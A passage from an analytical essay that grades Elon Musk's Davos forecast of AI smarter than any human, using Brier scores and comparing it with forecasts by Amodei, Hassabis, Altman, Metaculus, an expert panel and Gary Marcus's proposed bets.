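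According to srmanuel, on the day Musk posted about super intelligence, he again wrote "Welcome to the singularity", this time about version 15 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software and its claimed 25-fold improvement in safety. Safer driving software is not evidence that AI is smarter than any human, so his use of the phrase here suggests that it had become a general expression of excitement, including about a product he sells.

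#### Whether he declared himself right

The post implies that Musk thinks his forecast has come true, if he was using "super intelligence" in its older sense. But he doesn't say so explicitly, and he could later say he meant something else. In any case, his opinion can't decide the matter, because he never set a test for the forecast.

The post is more useful as evidence of what he believed. In late September he still expected that AI would not beat humans in every field until the end of 2027 or 2028. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the local smoothing proof and the Riemann proof all came between then and 22 November, so he may well have changed his mind for good reasons. Or he may have thought that AI could be superintelligent without yet beating humans in every field. That fits the usual definition, which requires AI to beat them only at *nearly* all mental tasks.

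His next remark on the subject doesn't clear this up. In early December, *Elon Musk Claims Only 'Superintelligence Robots' Can Prevent 'Total Societal Collapse'* (Welch, 2026) reported that Musk thinks only the arrival of such robots can save the United States from collapse. He was evidently still waiting for them, but "superintelligence robots" could now mean robots far cleverer than people or just robots that run on AI.

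## How the forecast scores against its wording and against other forecasts

A forecast that something "might" happen can't be proved wrong, because the word fits a 10% chance about as well as a 60% chance. Musk gave no probabilities at Davos, so scoring his forecast requires assigning them to his words.

### What "might" could be worth

The meteorologist Glenn Brier devised the usual tool for this, the Brier score. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

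score = (p − o)²,

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose Musk's "might" meant a 40% chance of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and his "no later than next year" meant a 95% chance by the end of 2027. The three possible outcomes are that such AI arrives by the end of 2026, arrives during 2027, or has not arrived by the end of 2027.

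| When such an AI first exists | Score for "might" (40%) | Score for "no later than next year" (95%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2026 | 0.36 | 0.0025 | 0.18 |
| During 2027 | 0.16 | 0.0025 | 0.08 |
| Later or never | 0.16 | 0.9025 | 0.53 |

The result for 2026 can change Musk's score on "might" by only 0.20, while the result for 2027 can change his other score by 0.90. Most of his risk therefore lies in the later deadline, 31 December 2027. He would score slightly better if the AI arrived in 2027 than if it arrived this month, because reading "might" as a 40% chance means he thought arrival in 2026 less likely than not.

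The 95% figure depends on which version of Musk's quote is used. Crowdfund Insider's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Smarter Than Humanity by 2030* (2026) ran his two sentences together and left out "I would say", so "might" can seem to cover both dates. In the Forum's transcript, the later date is in a separate sentence that doesn't include "might".

The 40% figure is even less certain. At 10%, Musk would score 0.81 if the forecast came true and 0.01 if it failed. At 70%, he would score 0.09 and 0.49 respectively. Anyone who chooses the number after seeing the outcome can therefore make him look good or bad. Even with the right number, one result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since 60% of the events he gives a 40% chance should not happen.

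The Brier score does reward honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is q but says p can expect a score of

(p − q)² + q × (1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q. If Musk believed 40% and said 80%, his expected score would rise from 0.24 to 0.40. But nobody pays him according to his Brier score, and investors may well reward exaggeration.

In April 2024 Musk made a similar forecast, that AI would "probably" be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists it as missed. If "probably" meant 70%, his Brier score was 0.49, about twice as bad as the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50%. By early September the site had settled five predictions, and only one had come true. The misses included Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Altman's that agents would join the workforce that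 year. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its sample isn't representative, but it does show that Musk is not the only AI executive to have named a date too early.

### What other people expected

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, came closest to Musk's dates. At Davos that week, where he spoke alongside Demis Hassabis, Zanny Minton Beddoes reminded Amodei of his forecast from the previous year. He had expected a model that could do everything a human can, at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields, by 2026 or 2027. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he still didn't think this would "turn out to be that far off".

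Unlike Musk, Amodei explained how it would happen. Models that are good at programming and AI research would help build models that are even better at both. He thought AI might be six to 12 months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish. But he allowed that the whole process could take a few years, because making chips and training models would still take time. Fortune (2026) reported his forecast more firmly, saying AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach Nobel-level research in two.

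Hassabis kept to his earlier estimate of a 50% chance that a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans would exist by the end of the decade. He expected programming and mathematics to be easier to automate because their output is verifiable, whereas checking a prediction about a chemical compound may require making it. He thought it "much much harder" for AI to come up with a question or theory than to solve an existing conjecture, and suspected one or two ingredients were still missing.

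Sam Altman wasn't at Davos, but Fortune reported that he had described AI as already starting to slip past human-level AGI towards superintelligence, which the magazine defined as AI smarter than all humans combined. He gave no date or probability, so no one can score this claim. Marcus quotes him as saying in September that he had not expected "a short-term trajectory to superintelligence" a year earlier, a few months before Davos, but that he now thought it might happen. Either he had changed his mind by Davos, or his "towards" implied nothing about speed.

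Forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI later than Musk expected AI smarter than any human. In late October 2025, the harder of the site's two AGI questions had a median date of June 2033, according to a listing on the easier question's page (Anthony, 2020). At some point between May and November 2026, the Metaculus median was 8 November 2030, more than two and a half years earlier, and forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving before late March 2028. Musk was in effect giving AI smarter than any human about a 95% chance by the end of 2027, while these forecasters gave less than 25% to AGI, which doesn't require AI to beat the smartest person.

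The median forecast for the easier question moved later instead. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had a median of 11 December 2026 when about 1,550 people had made forecasts. By the 2026 snapshot, with about 1,800 forecasters, the median was 3 September 2027. This delay is odd given how fast AI advanced in that period, but it may be because few developers have a reason to arrange the particular tests the question requires. Forecasters also expected the first superintelligence about 28 months after this milestone. Adding the two medians, a rough method, gives January 2030.

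The slowest forecasts came from a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and other experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from 20 April to 11 May. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
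- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labour would.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, said 2047. Together, the experts' figures imply about a 20% chance by 2039, 12 years after Musk's firm deadline. The definition is stricter than Musk's because it covers every desk job and sets a price limit, but looser because an AI could meet it while losing to the best person in each profession.

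### Whose expectations held up

Forecasts of slow progress did worst on the one-field reading. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. AI played a central part in proving the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026. Todd, who is on the expert panel, had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. That is almost as bad as the score Musk would get for missing his 2027 deadline.

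Experts also underestimated how quickly AI would learn to complete longer tasks. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026 a model would have a time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% reliability, a stricter measure than METR's usual 50%. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Since the experts underestimated progress over the next eight months, they may well have underestimated progress by 2050 too, though a software benchmark tests only part of what their definition requires.

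Some forecasts were about right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Forecasters seem to have been fairly good at extending a benchmark trend by a year, but much worse at predicting when AI would discover something new. Todd adds that most of them correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

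If "smarter than any human" means smarter in every field, Hassabis's forecast looks best, more for his reasons than for his date. AI advanced quickly in mathematics, where a computer can check the work, but did much less well at choosing questions and running open-ended research. His 50% forecast was also safe, because it will score 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives by 2030.

Results on paid work also favour the more cautious forecasters for now. The best agent matches ordinary freelancers on 41.3% of the Remote Labor Index's projects, while the expert panel's definition of AGI requires beating nine in ten professionals at nearly everything. But even forecasters who follow programming closely had to bring their dates forward. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) asked when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI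 for programming. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028. Amodei's forecast of six to 12 months for a similar but looser milestone expires in January 2027.

None of these people forecast quite what the whole-person reading describes, an AI ahead of each individual overall. The surprises in mathematics and long tasks make Musk's and Amodei's short timelines more plausible on that reading than they seemed in January. But they don't make Musk's 95% reasonable, because the fields where AI is weak still count in the comparison, and he gave no argument that AI would improve in them in time.

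### Marcus's case against Musk

Gary Marcus objects to how Musk makes forecasts as much as to the forecasts themselves. After Musk predicted in August that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, Marcus wrote that Musk had just "quietly" pushed the date back from 2025. The date did slip, but the August forecast was also harder to meet.

Marcus also argues that Musk's projections are often wrong, and "invariably in the same self-serving drive-up-his-stock direction". Musk's record gives this some support. Morris points out that Musk said for years that self-driving Teslas were coming soon, originally expected SpaceX to fly to Mars by 2024, and delivered the Cybertruck more than two years late. If these were ordinary honest errors, some of his products should have arrived early. But people who run ambitious companies tend to be very optimistic, and optimism could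 produce the same pattern without any thought of the share price.

Marcus complains that journalists report such predictions without checking the record of the person making them. Much of the Davos coverage fits this complaint, and several outlets even dropped the "might". When Musk gave 2027 or 2028 as the date for AI surpassing humans in "all fields" in September, Jin (2026) put the 2027 date in the headline, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*, and added below it that new AI models were coming out at a frightening speed. Marcus names Minton Beddoes as an exception because she challenged Musk in her interview for The Economist. Morris was also an exception, since he listed Musk's missed dates in his report on the 2024 forecast.

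#### The bets

Marcus says he offered Musk a million-dollar bet on the 2024 forecast and another on the August 2026 forecast, and that Musk answered neither offer. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) had already offered him a smaller bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*.

*$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* explains that Damion Hankejh, an investor who runs the company ingk.com, offered to raise Marcus's $1 million bet to $10 million. A few days later, Marcus wrote in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that he took Musk to mean AI that can do any intellectual work that any human can do. He and Hankejh would therefore win by finding a single piece of intellectual work that the very best people could do and AI could not.

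Marcus's terms are close to the every-field reading, which is the easiest one for him to win on. He had some basis for them in clearer remarks Musk had made on Joe Rogan's podcast that March. He would certainly have won at the end of 2025, and he would probably win today, since AI still can't write a Pulitzer-calibre book. But winning wouldn't have shown that some person was smarter overall than every AI. Several of his examples of what AI couldn't do, such as babysitting and riding a mountain bike through a forest, have little to do with being smart.

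Musk's silence is weak evidence that he doubted his own forecast. If he thought he had a 70% chance of winning $10 million and a 30% chance of losing it, the bet was worth $4 million to him on average, which is trivial for someone so rich. Marcus's terms also made his chance of winning much lower than 70%. But he passed up an easy opportunity to propose fairer terms, which would have shown what he meant by "smarter".

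#### How much the criticism proves

A financial interest in a forecast doesn't make it false, but it is a reason to check other evidence. Musk has also said things that don't help his own products. He called Claude Opus 5.5 a masterpiece and admitted that Grok 4.8 wasn't as good, which suggests that he doesn't only promote his company. Praising Claude hurts his interests less than it seems to, though, because his company supplies computing power to Anthropic, Claude's developer, and gains when investors believe in AI generally.

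Critics of fast timelines have made large errors too. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of mathematical breakthrough that came in 2026. Todd recalls that Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Rejecting every forecast from someone who profits from AI would have been a poor strategy over the past two years.

Todd suggests discounting such forecasts instead. He found that AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. Musk made his 2024 forecast 21 months before its deadline, so the same adjustment would put AI smarter than any one human somewhere between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2029. For his Davos forecasts, it would give December 2026 to October 2028 for the date he said AI "might" reach that level, and December 2027 to October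 2031 for his firm deadline.
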